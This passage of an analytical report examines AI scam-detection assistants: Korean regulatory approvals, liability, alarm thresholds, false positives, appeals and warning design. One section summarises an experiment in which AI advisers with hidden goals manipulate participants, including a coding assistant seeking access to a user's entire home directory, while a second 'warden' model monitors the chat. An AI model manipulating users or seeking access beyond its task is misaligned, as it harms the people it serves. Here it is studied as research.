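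South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, works through many of these problems with companies before they launch. In an advance review, a company submits its plan and agrees on safeguards with the regulator. If the company keeps to them, the regulator won't penalise it under the data protection law, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Breakthrough in Using Call Data for Developing AI to Prevent Voice Phishing*. KT and LG Uplus obtained approval in July 2025 for an AI system that detects scammers' numbers (Lee, 2025, *KT, LG Uplus get PIPC approval for AI-powered phishing-detection model*).

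The state also supplies training data. Under an agreement that six public bodies signed in 2024, the financial regulator passes on recordings from victims' reports, and the National Forensic Service removes identifying details before companies receive them. SK Telecom was due to get text from about 21,000 calls to train a small model that runs on phones. Developers can therefore train on real scams without collecting their customers' conversations.

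A review was not enough for voiceprints, because no company can expect a suspected scammer to consent to their use. The regulator therefore supported an exemption under the regulatory sandbox, a scheme that lets companies test services the ordinary rules would block. The regulator, KT and the forensic service spent ten months on the design, according to *AI 보이스피싱 탐지, 대통령상 받았다* (박, 2026). The design uses only features extracted from the forensic service's recordings, and nobody can turn these features back into speech. It compares them with a caller's voice only on the user's phone. The exemption also set conditions to prevent leaks and misuse and to protect the rights of the people whose voices are in the collection.

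KT's service, launched in July 2025, was the first to use the exemption, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KT Commercializes Real-Time Voice Phishing Detection with Speaker Recognition*. The regulator later extended the exemption to LG Uplus and SK Telecom, and in 2026 to Samsung's standard phone app. The Samsung decision matters most for third parties because it moves the technique from services a carrier's customers choose to software that comes with the phone.

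By September 2026, the services had issued 5,782 "dangerous voice" alerts. That total doesn't show how many callers were criminals. Reported losses from phone scams fell by 43.2% in the first year of a wider government campaign, but the campaign included many other measures, so the drop is weak evidence that voiceprints reduced losses.

This system poses two risks to honest callers. The phone has to measure every caller's voice to find the few that match the collection, though comparing voices on the device limits this risk. Someone whose voice is in the collection by mistake could also trigger warnings on strangers' phones without knowing why, so people need a way to find out whether they have an entry and have it removed.

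### When liability rewards reading

A company that has to pay for fraud has a reason to look harder for it. South Korea's parliament is considering a bill that would make financial companies refund all or part of a phone-scam victim's loss even when they weren't at fault. The banks argue that making only financial companies pay is unfair, because phone companies and investigators also take part in preventing these scams.

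The phone companies' association, KTOA, objected on 30 September 2026 to making phone companies compensate voice-phishing victims regardless of fault (안, 2026, *통신업계 "보이스피싱 배상책임?⋯통신사가 불법 감청하란 얘기"*). KTOA said that banks can see and stop payments, while phone companies have no access to accounts and must by law keep calls secret. It argued that such liability would amount to forcing phone companies into illegal wiretapping and censorship, and that by the same logic phone makers and social networks should pay too. It compared the idea to charging a car-hire firm for a robbery because the robbers used its car.

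KTOA cited two foreign schemes in support:

| Scheme | Who pays | When they pay | Incentive to read conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, since October 2024 | The sending and receiving banks, half each | When a customer has been tricked into sending money | Strong for banks, absent for phone companies |
| Singapore | The bank, or the phone company if the bank did its duty | Only when the payer has breached a set duty, in certain text-message phishing scams | Weak beyond the set duties |
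| The Korean bill | Financial companies | Even without fault | Strong for financial companies |
| The Korean bill, if phone companies shared the cost | Both | Even without fault | Strong for both |

In Singapore, a victim gets nothing under the scheme if the bank and the phone company both met their duties. The scheme also excludes payments the victim authorised, so it does not cover romance and investment scams. A phone company there gains little by listening to calls, but many victims bear the whole loss. The British scheme protects far more victims, but it gives banks a lasting incentive to collect more information about their customers.

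KTOA is right about that incentive but overstates the legal obstacle. All three Korean carriers already offer services that analyse what callers say, and KTOA itself lists AI detection among its members' precautions. The carriers run this analysis on the customer's phone, with the regulator's involvement. Secretly monitoring calls across the network would raise different legal questions.

The more likely danger is that consent becomes less free. A carrier that pays for every scam might turn screening on by default or offer worse terms to customers who refuse it. A bank might argue that a victim was careless to turn the assistant off and deserves no refund. Lawmakers could prevent this by tying liability to specific precautions, as Singapore does, or by stating that a refund can't be reduced because a customer refused to have their conversations read. Under either approach, Daniel's interests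 need separate protection because he isn't the customer the refund rules protect.

### Legal questions to settle before launch

1. Where might the people on each side of the conversation be, and does any of those places require everyone's consent?
2. Could the operator use the content for its own purposes, even if it promises not to?
3. Does the other person receive a notice that explains what is happening, early enough to object or hang up?
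4. Does anything leave the device, including a score, a link or a report to a bank?
5. Does the screening protect the service itself, as spam filtering does, or does it search conversations for particular content?
6. Does it measure voices, and if so, which law or exemption allows that without the caller's consent?
7. How can someone who never installed the assistant correct a mistake about them?
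8. Who pays when a scam gets through, and does a customer lose any protection by declining to be screened?

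## Setting the threshold for an alarm

A classifier gives each call a score, and the operator decides how high that score must be before the assistant interrupts anyone. Because scams are rare, that decision depends mostly on how the classifier scores honest calls.

Suppose an assistant screens a million calls, 200 of them scams, and catches 90% of the scams. The table compares three versions of it.

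| Version | Calls screened | Scams flagged | Honest calls flagged | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% false positive rate | 1,000,000 | 180 | 9,998 | 1.8% |
| 0.05% false positive rate | 1,000,000 | 180 | 500 | 26% |
| 1% false positive rate, known contacts exempt | 100,000 | 180 | 998 | 15% |

If each person takes about 1,000 calls a year, these calls are one year's worth for 1,000 people. The first version would give each person about ten false warnings a year, and fewer than one in five people would get a correct warning. The second version would give a typical user one false warning every two years.

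Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that searches computer logs for break-ins. He imagined a small office whose machines produce a million log entries a day, of which 20 come from intruders. Even if the software caught all 20 and wrongly flagged only one legitimate entry in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false. If it caught only 70% of the intruders' entries, the share of alarms that were real would fall from 66% to 58%. If it instead caught them all but wrongly flagged one legitimate entry in 1,000, that share would fall to about 2%.

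The same arithmetic makes a vendor's precision figure meaningless without the base rate. In *PhreshPhish* (2025), a benchmark for detecting phishing websites, 46% of the pages in the main test set are phishing. The benchmark also includes versions in which the share ranges from 5% down to 0.05%, and every model tested did worse as phishing became rarer. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) considers a hypothetical defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest interactions. Its precision is 47.6% if one interaction in 100 is an attack, and 0.9% if one in 10,000 is. The paper recommends that vendors report precision across a plausible range of base rates, since nobody knows the true rate exactly.

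The lower end of that range is the realistic one for British bank transfers. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), written for the payments regulator, puts authorised scams at £116 in every £1 million that customers send through Faster Payments, the country's instant transfer system, or roughly £1 in every £8,600.

### What exempting known contacts gains and loses

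The table assumes that an exemption for known contacts removes 900,000 honest calls from screening and no scams, but real exemptions also remove some scams. A criminal who hijacks a friend's messaging account writes as a known contact, and so does a romance scammer whose number the victim has saved. If 40 of the 200 scams came from known contacts, the assistant would catch 144 instead of 180, and its recall over all scams would fall from 90% to 72%. A vendor that tested it only on calls from strangers could still report 90%.

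Google's Scam Detection for calls skips saved contacts and runs only on calls the phone has already identified as potential scams. This should raise precision considerably, but Google gives no false positive rate in its announcement, so a buyer can't tell by how much.

An operator that exempts trusted contacts from checks can catch some of the scams it would otherwise miss by still checking their requests. Ho, Khushu and Raza point out that limiting checks to high-value decisions also raises the base rate of scams among the cases checked. A friend's hijacked account could then send ordinary messages unchecked, but a request for £800 would trigger a check. The bank may be best placed to run that check, since it sees the payment without reading the chat.

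### A rule for when to act

Precision alone can't settle where the threshold should be, because a mistaken warning and a mistaken block do very different amounts of harm. The operator needs three quantities:

- C is the cost of a false alarm.
- L is the loss at stake if the call or payment is a scam.
- e is the share of that loss that the action averts, on average.

Let p be the probability that a particular call is a scam. If the assistant acts, the expected benefit is p × eL and the expected cost is (1 − p) × C. Acting is worthwhile when the benefit is larger:

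p × eL > (1 − p) × C

Rearranging gives the threshold:

p > C ÷ (C + eL)

Suppose a scam would cost the victim £1,000. Perhaps 30% of victims would heed a warning, while a mistaken warning about an honest caller would cause about £2 worth of annoyance. Blocking the scam would prevent 90% of the loss, but mistakenly blocking an honest caller would cost £100 in missed appointments and late payments.

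| Action | C | eL | Threshold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Warning | £2 | £300 | 0.7% |
| Block | £100 | £900 | 10% |

All these values are invented, but the gap between the two thresholds would remain even if the values changed a lot. The gap also explains how an assistant with poor precision can be worth having. The first version in the opening table, with its 9,998 false alarms, would prevent £54,000 of losses by issuing warnings, while causing annoyance valued at about £20,000. If it blocked calls instead, it would prevent £162,000 of losses but do almost £1 million of damage.

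Above the 10% threshold, blocking is better than doing nothing, but on these figures warning is better still until the probability reaches about 14%. Below that, the extra losses that a block prevents don't make up for the extra harm to honest callers.

The potential loss matters as much as the probability of a scam. If the same 30% of victims heed the warning, a warning about a £50 payment would be justified only when the probability of a scam is above about 12%, while for a £20,000 payment the threshold would be 0.03%. An operator that uses a single threshold for all payments will therefore warn people too often about small payments or miss the transfers that ruin them.

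Sahami and colleagues set their spam filter's threshold at 99.9%, which by this formula treats losing a real email as 999 times as bad as letting a junk one through. That is reasonable when the junk is an advert that the user can delete in a second. In the scam example, however, missing a chance to warn is 150 times as bad as a false warning, so the threshold should be much lower. A mail provider that adds scam detection to its spam filter and keeps the old threshold will miss most of the scams it could usefully have flagged.

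The rule also needs accurate probabilities. Naive Bayes filters give probabilities that are too extreme when related words occur together, and a language model's "90% likely" may be no more reliable. Before applying the formula, the operator should check that about one in ten calls scored at 10% is a scam.

### Why the threshold can't stay where it is

The formula treats e as fixed, but e depends on whether people still pay attention to the alarms. Axelsson expected operators of a low-precision system to learn to ignore every alarm, including the real ones. He had no experiments on computer security, but studies of people who supervise power stations and paper mills suggested to him that most would have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false.

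If that holds for phone users, a warning threshold of 0.7% produces enough false warnings to make that threshold too low. Suppose that after a dozen false warnings only 5% of victims heed a real one, instead of 30%. The value of a warning falls from £300 to £50, and the correct threshold rises to 3.8%. Most of the warnings that the operator thought worthwhile now fall below the correct threshold, and those same warnings made the user less attentive.

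An operator can allow for this by including it in C. Suppose a user will face one real scam in the next few years, a warning about it would be worth £300, and each false alarm makes that warning 1% less effective. Each false alarm then costs £3 in lost protection plus £2 in annoyance, which raises the threshold from 0.7% to 1.6%. Nobody has good measurements of that 1%, but an operator can estimate it by tracking how often users dismiss warnings, and whether people who have seen several false ones dismiss the next one faster.

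A threshold that produced one false alarm in 1,000 legitimate payments last spring may produce two in December, when people buy presents from shops they have never paid before. *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) describes a payment model that keeps recalculating its threshold from the latest scores to stay near a target false alarm rate of 0.15% of legitimate payments. In the test, the rate was 0.167%.

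A budget like this keeps users from getting too many alarms and lets a bank plan how many staff it needs, but it doesn't account for the losses. If the bank calculates the threshold from all recent payments and scams surge, their high scores raise the threshold just when more alarms would be justified. Someone therefore needs the authority to raise the budget.

*PixSim* (2026) simulates fraud on instant payments such as Brazil's Pix. When the mix of frauds moved away from the one in the training data and the model wasn't retrained, wrongly blocked payments rose by 5% under a policy in which analysts made every decision, and by 14% under one that also blocked the highest-scoring payments automatically. In another run, halving the number of analysts reduced wrongful blocks, but only because fewer alerts reached an analyst, so a bank that reports fewer wrongful blocks may just have a smaller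 fraud team.

### Waiting for more evidence during a call

An assistant that listens to a live call compares a score with the threshold many times. If each of 30 turns in the conversation has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the assistant will wrongly interrupt about 3% of honest calls. The turns of a real call aren't independent, so the true figure would be lower, but a buyer should still ask for the false-alarm rate per call.

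*It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models on transcripts of Chinese phone calls. The models classified each call as fraud or safe after every turn. They caught nearly all the scams, but also flagged many honest calls that involved identity checks, financial details or an urgent decision. In one of these, an airline agent was helping a customer change a flight, and the model classified the call as fraud at the fifteenth turn, when the agent mentioned payment of the change fee.

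The researchers then let the models wait by giving them a third answer, "uncertain". With that option, the flight call ended with the correct verdict after 28 turns. On synthetic calls, the precision of Baidu's ERNIE model rose from 0.70 to 0.85 while its recall fell from 1.00 to 0.94.

Those scores imply that about half the test calls were scams, and that ERNIE wrongly flagged roughly 41% of the honest ones before the change and 16% after. Either rate would be too high for use on ordinary calls. But the honest calls in this set were deliberately full of suspicious words. On transcripts of real calls, ERNIE's precision was much higher, at 0.94 before the change and 1.00 after.

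Precision doesn't account for the harm that a late warning fails to prevent. A warning at the twenty-eighth turn is useless to someone who read out a passcode at the twentieth, so e falls as the call goes on. The assistant should warn on less evidence just before the user does something irreversible than during the greetings.

### False alarms in working systems

Detectors for company email have the best published record. BEC-Guard and the detector for hijacked work accounts each raised fewer than four false alarms per million emails, but both could compare a message with an organisation's past correspondence. An assistant monitoring a first phone call from a stranger has no such history to use.

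Banks accept far more false alarms. Pay.UK, which runs Britain's retail payment systems, tested models that look for fraud across many banks at once. *Pay.UK’s Fraud Detection Pilot Exceeds Expectations, Detecting Over £112m Worth of Fraud* (2024) reports that the models detected 40% more fraud on average, at a false positive ratio of 5:1. That ratio usually means five false alerts for each correct one, a precision of about 17%. The models were tested on historic transactions, according to Finextra's *Pay.UK hails fraud detection pilot results*, so no customer had to wait while a bank investigated.

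More recent tests have produced better results, but on data where fraud is far more common than in practice. The payment model with the 0.15% false-alarm budget achieved a precision of 85.7%, with 1,141 correct alarms and 190 false ones, in a test where 3.4% of payments were fraudulent. If only one payment in 10,000 were fraudulent, which is close to the British fraud rate by value, the same model's precision would be under 2%. Because its budget was so tight, the model also missed 72% of the fraud in the test.

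*Project Hertha*, by the BIS Innovation Hub and the Bank of England, simulated 1.8 million bank accounts, 1% of which belonged to money launderers. Each model could flag 1% of accounts, so there were as many flags as illicit accounts. Banks working alone found 44% of the illicit accounts, which means the other 56% of the flagged accounts, about 10,000, belonged to innocent people. With help from a model with access to payments across all the banks, they found 12% more illicit accounts, but about half of the flagged accounts still belonged to innocent people.

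Figures from live bank controls are much harder to find. Frontier Economics asked British payment firms how the refund rules introduced in October 2024 had affected them. The firms described more warnings, questions, delays and freezes, but did not provide comparable data on false positives, how many payments they held or how many of those were legitimate. One firm reported freezing more payments than ever. Another said it held more at first, then flagged fewer genuine payments as it adjusted its controls. Scam losses fell over the same period, so the controls probably helped, but nobody knows how many legitimate payments they delayed for each scam they stopped. To judge that trade-off, regulators will have to require firms to report these figures.

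### Who gets flagged by mistake

An average false positive rate can hide a large burden on a few people. In the earlier example, 99,800 honest calls from strangers produced 998 false alarms. If 2,000 of those calls come from debt advisers and the assistant flags a fifth of them, the advisers account for 2% of the calls and 40% of the false alarms. The rate for all other honest callers is 0.6%, and the product still meets its 1% target.

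Debt advisers could plausibly set off false alarms because so much of their work resembles a scam. They call people they have never met, ask about bank accounts, and press for a decision before a court date. A small charity has a related problem with email. It may have no history with the recipient and a new website that few people visit, and detectors such as BEC-Guard treat new or obscure websites as signs of an attack. A large company sending the same appeal has years of delivered mail, which makes its email look more trustworthy.

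Language can have a similar effect. Older filters learned to treat clumsy grammar as a sign of fraud, which counts against anyone writing in a second language. If speech recognition garbles a dialect, the classifier may receive a transcript that is stranger than the actual conversation. Ho, Khushu and Raza warn that norms of conversation and persuasion vary between cultures, so signals such as pressure or a sudden change of topic may produce more false positives where nobody has tested them. They want developers to report the share of honest interactions that go uninterrupted in each language and setting. Few developers do, so the size of the disparity can only be guessed.

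The threshold formula can make this worse if the operator counts only its own user's inconvenience. A mistaken warning may cost the user £2, but the caller may lose a client, and the client may lose advice that would have prevented an eviction. If the full cost is £50, the threshold for a warning rises from 0.7% to 14%. The callers who bear that cost aren't the operator's customers, so the operator has little commercial reason to include it.

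Errors also hurt some customers more than others. One British firm told Frontier Economics that it concentrated its checks on elderly people with large balances and little technical experience, to avoid bothering everyone else. The formula partly supports this, since these customers have more to lose and scammers may target them more. But a false alarm may also hurt them more. A consumer group described a scam victim who could barely leave home and relied on online banking, so a frozen account was a serious hardship. For business customers, the firms worried most about blocking payroll runs, supplier payments and property purchases.

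### Quarantine, release and appeal

An operator can reduce the harm from false alarms without reducing their number. One way is quarantine, which holds suspicious messages in a separate folder so that mistakes can be reversed. If eL is still £900, and deleting a real email costs £100 but holding it for a day costs £5, quarantine lowers the threshold from 10% to about 0.6%. The operator can then stop many more scams for the same total harm.

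That calculation fails if nobody opens the folder. If a job offer expires on Friday and the applicant finds it on Monday, holding it did the same harm as deleting it. A daily summary of held messages helps, but it also shows the user the scams. Letting the user release messages carries a similar risk, because a victim who is expecting an email from the "investment manager" will release it. Company systems often have an administrator decide instead, which is safer but means a colleague reads the message.

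For payments, the equivalent of release is a quick investigation. New Zealand's Banking Ombudsman, Nicola Sladden, has defended fraud-check delays as a small inconvenience compared with losing thousands of dollars, according to Scoop's *Fraud Check Delays Well Worth The Inconvenience, Says Banking Ombudsman*. At five false alerts for each real one, the delays are worthwhile as long as each one costs an honest customer less than a fifth of what a correct alert saves. An hour's delay will usually meet that condition, but a week without access to wages may not.

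The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, reviewed 12 firms for *Anti-fraud controls and complaint handling in firms* (2023) and found that many tracked their commercial risk more closely than the effect on customers. Some answered complaints slowly, and some sent unclear or even accusatory letters. The FCA expects firms to investigate a frozen account quickly, keep the customer informed and help anyone the freeze leaves in acute difficulty. It accepts that a bank must withhold information that would tip off a real criminal. An innocent customer may therefore get only a vague explanation, which makes a mistaken freeze hard to contest.

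Complaints are also a poor measure of how many mistakes a bank makes. Frontier Economics heard that Britain's financial ombudsman receives relatively few complaints about delayed payments. Most customers may accept the checks, and some firms reported that some customers were grateful for them. But people whose payment goes through the next day may also not bother to complain.

People outside the service most need a way to appeal its decisions, but they are the least likely to have one. A charity whose fundraising email is quarantined gets no notice of it, and a caller whom the assistant labels a likely scammer knows only that the other person hung up. Brazil has begun to address this problem for payments. According to *PixSim*, people whose Pix account identifiers carry a fraud marker have been able to contest it and have it removed since September 2026. A screening assistant could similarly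 give senders a public page where they can check whether it is flagging their number or domain, with a deadline for a human to review a challenge. When an appeal succeeds, the service should also correct the model or reputation list that caused the mistake, so that the sender doesn't have to appeal again.

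## Warning the user and leaving the choice to them

A warning is the mildest response a screening assistant can make. The user can dismiss it and carry on, so a mistaken warning does little harm, but a correct one may have no effect. Research on scam detection often doesn't test whether warnings change what users do. *It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment*, by Shen and colleagues, leaves the design of the warnings and any study with users to future work. Google says its call alerts have made people more cautious, citing a survey of early users, but gives no figures from it.

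### A second model that advises in private

The best evidence that warnings can change decisions comes from the experiment by Wachowiak and colleagues, although the manipulator in it was an AI adviser and not a phone scammer. They recruited 120 people online, with an average age of about 30. Each person made four decisions and talked each one over with an AI:

- Hiring. The participant chose between two candidates. A manipulative adviser pushed the weaker one.
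- File access. A coding assistant was helping to build a website. A manipulative one tried to get access to the participant's whole home directory.
- Board pitch. The participant chose between a bold business plan and a safe one. A manipulative adviser pushed the bold plan, although the data suggested it could pay less.
- Investment. The participant chose one of three funds. A manipulative broker pushed a worse fund that paid the broker a high fee.

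Every participant met two advisers with a hidden goal and two honest ones. Some participants also had a "warden", a second model that read the chat and could send them a private note after each of the adviser's messages. The warden couldn't block anything or see the adviser's hidden reasoning. Its instructions were to stay silent unless it found clear signs of manipulation, and then to write two or three sentences that included one concrete action. It ran on an older, weaker Gemini model than the adviser.

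Without the warden, participants made the choice that the manipulative adviser wanted 65.4% of the time. With it, they did so 30.4% of the time. (Both figures include people who would have made that choice anyway, so 65.4% overstates how many the adviser actually swayed.)

| Decision | Fall in the manipulative adviser's success | Effect of the warden when the adviser was honest |
|---|---:|---|
| Investment | 45 points | Fewer good choices |
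| File access | 39 points | Users offered narrower access |
| Board pitch | 38 points | More good choices |
| Hiring | 19 points | Fewer good choices |

The hiring result was not statistically significant (p = 0.0985), meaning that a fall at least that large would happen about one time in ten even if the warden had no effect. The adviser had been about as successful there as in the other decisions, so the difference came from the warden. A plausible reason is that the other decisions had clearer problems for the warden to point out. A website project doesn't need someone's entire home directory, and anyone can calculate a fund's expected return, but it is harder to show which of two job candidates with different strengths is better.

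### When the adviser was honest

Among participants who talked to honest advisers, those with a warden made the right decision less often, by an average of 8.6 percentage points. In one note from the hiring exercise, the warden accused an honest adviser of "introducing new doubts about your chosen candidate" just after the user had stated a preference. A manipulative adviser would do that, but so would a good colleague who thought the user was about to hire the wrong person.

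The investment notes were inconsistent. In one chat, the warden correctly advised a user to stick with a fund called Anchor because it had the best expected return. In another, it objected that an honest broker was "consistently emphasizing Anchor". It also encouraged some users who already worried about the worst outcome to give that worry more weight, although their stated goal was the highest return.

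Half the advisers in this experiment were manipulative, which is far more than most people meet. For every 100 manipulative conversations the warden prevented 35 bad decisions, and for every 100 honest ones it cost 8.6 good ones. The two effects cancel out when the share of manipulative advisers is

8.6 ÷ (8.6 + 35) ≈ 20%

If one adviser in 100 were manipulative, the warden would improve 35 decisions and worsen about 850 in 10,000 conversations. This comparison understates the warden's value, because losing one's savings is much worse than picking the second-best fund, and because the 8.6 points include people who sensibly shared less of their computer. The estimate rests on only 240 honest conversations. Even so, a warden that runs in every chat needs a much higher threshold than the one in this experiment, or a way to run only where manipulation is likely.

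Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which language models played the users, across 14 scenarios. Manipulative advisers got their way in 34.7% of these without a warden and 12.3% with one, but honest advisers lost 14.8 points. The simulations were cheap enough to compare different designs:

- A warden no more capable than the simulated user cut the manipulative adviser's success to 13.5%, and one as capable as the adviser cut it to 10.8%. This is encouraging for assistants that have to run on a phone.
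- When the warden could explain its concern, the adviser succeeded 23 points less often than when it could send only a fixed notice of risk.
- Instructing the simulated user to be sceptical from the start worked nearly as well as some wardens, though several wardens did better.

The simulated users followed the warden's advice much more closely than the human users did. An operator can therefore use the simulations to help choose between two wordings, but not to predict how many customers will follow the advice.

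### Predicting what the scammer will say next

In a scam call, the victim's doubts rise and fall as the story develops. *SCRIPTMIND* measured this with 90 South Korean adults, who listened to a staged call from a fake prosecutor. They knew the caller might be a real investigator or a scammer. After each of the call's five stages, they rated the caller on a scale where 1 to 3 meant an investigator and 5 to 7 meant a scammer.

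One group of 30 heard the call with no help, and another saw a single warning when the caller asked for financial details. As the call went on, the third group saw the Korean model's predictions of the scammer's next line, based on the conversation so far.

| Stage of the call | No warning | One warning, at stage 4 | Predictions throughout |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1. The caller describes a case | 5.07 | 5.40 | 5.63 |
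| 2. He links the listener to it | 4.80 | 4.77 | 5.60 |
| 3. He sets up a "recorded investigation" | 4.13 | 3.87 | 4.63 |
| 4. He asks about bank accounts | 5.23 | 6.00 | 6.27 |
| 5. He threatens a summons | 4.43 | 5.63 | 5.73 |

Suspicion fell in every group at stage 3, when the caller was going through procedure and asking for nothing. It jumped when he turned to bank accounts. It then fell again among participants who got no warning, but stayed high in both groups that had received help. The differences between the groups were statistically significant only at the last two stages.

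*SCRIPTMIND* concludes that predictions work better than a single alert, which it found had no significant effect (p = 0.339). But that test averaged suspicion over the whole call, including three stages before the alert appeared. By stage 5, the group with one warning scored 5.63 and the group with predictions scored 5.73, so a single warning at the right moment may have worked almost as well.

Other features of the experiment favoured the predictions. The researchers showed only those they judged accurate, and added an alert sound, the police logo and a banner labelling the call a scam. They never played a genuine call, so we can't tell from the scores whether the predictions helped people recognise a scammer or would have made them suspicious of a real prosecutor too.

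*Spot the Scam* (2026), an experiment with younger and older adults, found that its interventions made participants more cautious about emails but no better at telling scams from genuine messages.

A similar test in Singapore did include honest conversations. Tan, See and Kok (2025), in *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)*, showed 78 people eight chats, half of them scams. Some participants also saw a scam score and a prediction of what a scammer would be likely to send next. The prediction should match what the other person writes next if the chat is a scam, and look absurd if it is honest. Participants with this help identified 97.0% of the scams, compared with 88.2% without it, and correctly recognized slightly more of the honest chats (93.5% compared with 91.0%).

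Nearly all the measurable gain came from the job scam, which only 64% of unaided participants recognised. The help raised the chance of a correct answer there by 23 to 31 percentage points. Unaided participants already recognised the other three scams at least 94% of the time. The help was also unrealistically good, because Tan and colleagues set the scores by hand, knowing which chats were scams, and based the predictions on the scammer's actual next message. A working product would sometimes show a high score beside a real job offer.

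### How warnings lose their force

Modern browser warnings are very effective against malware and phishing sites, though early ones mostly failed, according to *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation* (2020), which cites a study of more than 25 million browser warnings. The paper also describes a study in which 79% of participants turned back at a warning that filled the page, but only 13% did so when the warning appeared within the page.

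A browser has an advantage over an assistant that monitors conversations because it can stop users before they read any of a fake site. When the assistant warns of a scam, the user often already believes the scammer.

One reason warnings fail is habituation: people respond less to them as they get used to them. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) reports that brain scans have shown people reacting less to a security warning the second time they see it, and less again with each repetition. The effect can spread to other warnings, so a customer used to tapping through their bank's pop-ups may do the same with a scam alert on their phone. Attention recovers after a period without warnings. Showing fewer alerts should therefore make each one more effective, and the Payment Systems Regulator's *Using behavioural economics to understand and prevent APP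 fraud* suggests that banks target warnings at risky payments and remove them from low-risk ones.

*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises an experiment with 438 students that varied four features of a phishing warning, including how many people had reported the email and how often the warnings were right. The accuracy rate had the most influence. Higher accuracy led participants to follow the warnings more, catch more phishing and wrongly reject fewer genuine emails.

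Generic warnings give people little reason to stop. Professional Security reports that the consumer group Which? asked two academics to review British banks' payment warnings. One reviewer, Petko Kusev, thought it perfectly rational for customers to ignore the general messages that five banks displayed. In a survey for the vendor Tunic Pay, only 33% of British adults said they read fraud warnings before paying, according to The Paypers' *Research by Tunic Pay Opinium shows banks scam warnings fail*.

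Banks may have had a reason to display such warnings anyway. Under the voluntary refund code that began in 2019, some banks refused to repay victims who had clicked past a warning, according to Which?'s *Banks denying refunds to scam victims who ignore new warnings*. If a warning protects the operator from claims, it gains by showing the warning to everyone, even though this makes customers less likely to read it.

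Other warnings come too late. The second academic, Patrick Fagan, raised this concern about the banks' messages, many of which appear only once the customer has decided to pay. Tan and colleagues attribute the problem to anchoring, in which victims form an early belief that the other person is genuine, then interpret later evidence to fit it. This is why bank staff have sometimes failed to talk customers out of a transfer, and a pop-up is unlikely to do better. The Payment Systems Regulator raises the possibility of warning people earlier, on the marketplace where they find the goods.

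Scammers can also undermine warnings. *SCRIPTMIND* notes that a caller can answer a "fake prosecutor" warning with forged court documents or a legal threat. In the real calls behind its script, the caller forbids the victim to discuss the case and asks whether anyone else is in the room, claiming that other voices would spoil the recording. This leaves the victim with nobody to show the warning to. A caller could also say in advance that the bank's app "always flags government transfers", so that he looks well informed when the warning appears.

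### Designs that did better

The successful designs interrupted people, gave a reason they could check, or made the safe option easy. Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca (2023), in *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era*, tested several approaches in an online experiment with a mobile banking app. Redesigned calls to action, the prompts that direct a customer to the next step, made the frauds much less successful, while traditional risk warnings had much weaker effects. Someone in the middle of a payment may benefit more from a clear alternative to "Continue" than from another warning about fraud.

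The evidence that giving reasons helps is less consistent. Explanations helped in the warden simulations, but in a separate test by Tan and colleagues, adding a reasoning model's explanations did not make people more accurate. A specific reason can also mislead if it is wrong, like the advice to check the staff directory in the rental scams tested by Xu and colleagues.

When someone opens a banking app while sharing their screen during a call, Android shows a warning with a 30-second pause and lets them end the call and stop sharing with one tap. Google says the pause is meant to break the "spell" of false urgency. That is plausible for a fake bank emergency, in which the scammer needs the victim to act at once, but much less plausible for a romance scam that has lasted three months. Google reports no comparison with a warning that lacked the pause, so the effect of the pause itself is unknown.

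For Majik B.'s call from the fake bank, a weak warning would read, "This call may be a scam. Be careful." A better one might read, "The caller wants you to move money to a 'safe account'. Banks don't ask for this. Hang up and ring the number on your card." He could check that against what he had just heard, and a large button could let him end the call. This wording still works if the caller has told him to expect a warning, because it addresses what the caller is asking him to do.

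### Relying on the assistant

People may become less careful once they have an assistant. Suppose 100 customers a year would lose money to a scam without an assistant, and its warnings save 30% of those who get drawn in. If customers became so much less careful that 143 got drawn in, about 100 would still lose money, as many as without the assistant. Nobody has measured whether this happens. The warden and *SCRIPTMIND* experiments tested people in a single session, which is too short for habits to change.

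Some reliance on a protective tool is healthy. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* describes research on phishing-website detectors in which people whose trust matched the tool's reliability relied on it more, and those who relied on it more avoided more phishing sites. The danger is trusting a tool more than its reliability warrants. Participants in the warden experiment rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5 on average, although its notes about honest advisers were often wrong. They had no way to know that, because nobody told them during the experiment which advisers were honest.

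People can also benefit from help they don't consider helpful. In the Singapore study, participants under 25 were about 22 points worse than those aged 25 to 44 at recognising the job scam, and were far less likely to call the predictions helpful. Yet those under 25 who received help did better than those who didn't. An operator that relies on satisfaction surveys might remove a feature that protects the users who dislike it.

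An operator can directly test how much people rely on an AI's verdicts by planting mistakes in them. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) did this with 167 security analysts, who each sorted 25 reported emails. Some analysts saw an AI agent's verdicts, in which the researchers had deliberately included both false alarms and malicious emails marked as safe. This design can show whether people accept each kind of mistake.

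Approving a malicious email is the more worrying error for a phone assistant, because users may treat its silence as clearance. Suppose Marta thinks there is a 20% chance that a caller is a scammer, which is odds of 0.25. Her assistant catches 70% of such scams and flags 1% of honest calls. If it stays silent, the odds become

0.25 × (0.30 ÷ 0.99) ≈ 0.076

or a probability of about 7%. Silence is some evidence that the call is honest, but one call in 14 like this would still be a scam. If the assistant wasn't running at all, the probability is still 20%.

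A user who sees no warning may not know whether the software checked the conversation and found nothing or didn't check it at all. Google's call detection skips saved contacts, and its chat detection gives no warnings while the user is inside the chat app. A small "not checked" label would remove that confusion. A green tick would make it worse, since many users would read it as a guarantee that the conversation is safe.

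Long periods without visible harm can also make people less careful. *Digital Security Under Compound Threats* (2026), a study of North Korean defectors in China, found that some participants relaxed their precautions because nothing bad had happened, although they understood the threat no better than before. The defectors were in far more danger than an ordinary phone user, so the finding is only suggestive. But a slow scam also involves months in which nothing seems wrong, and an assistant that gives no warning during that time could make the user feel safer.

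### Whether advice leaves people free to choose

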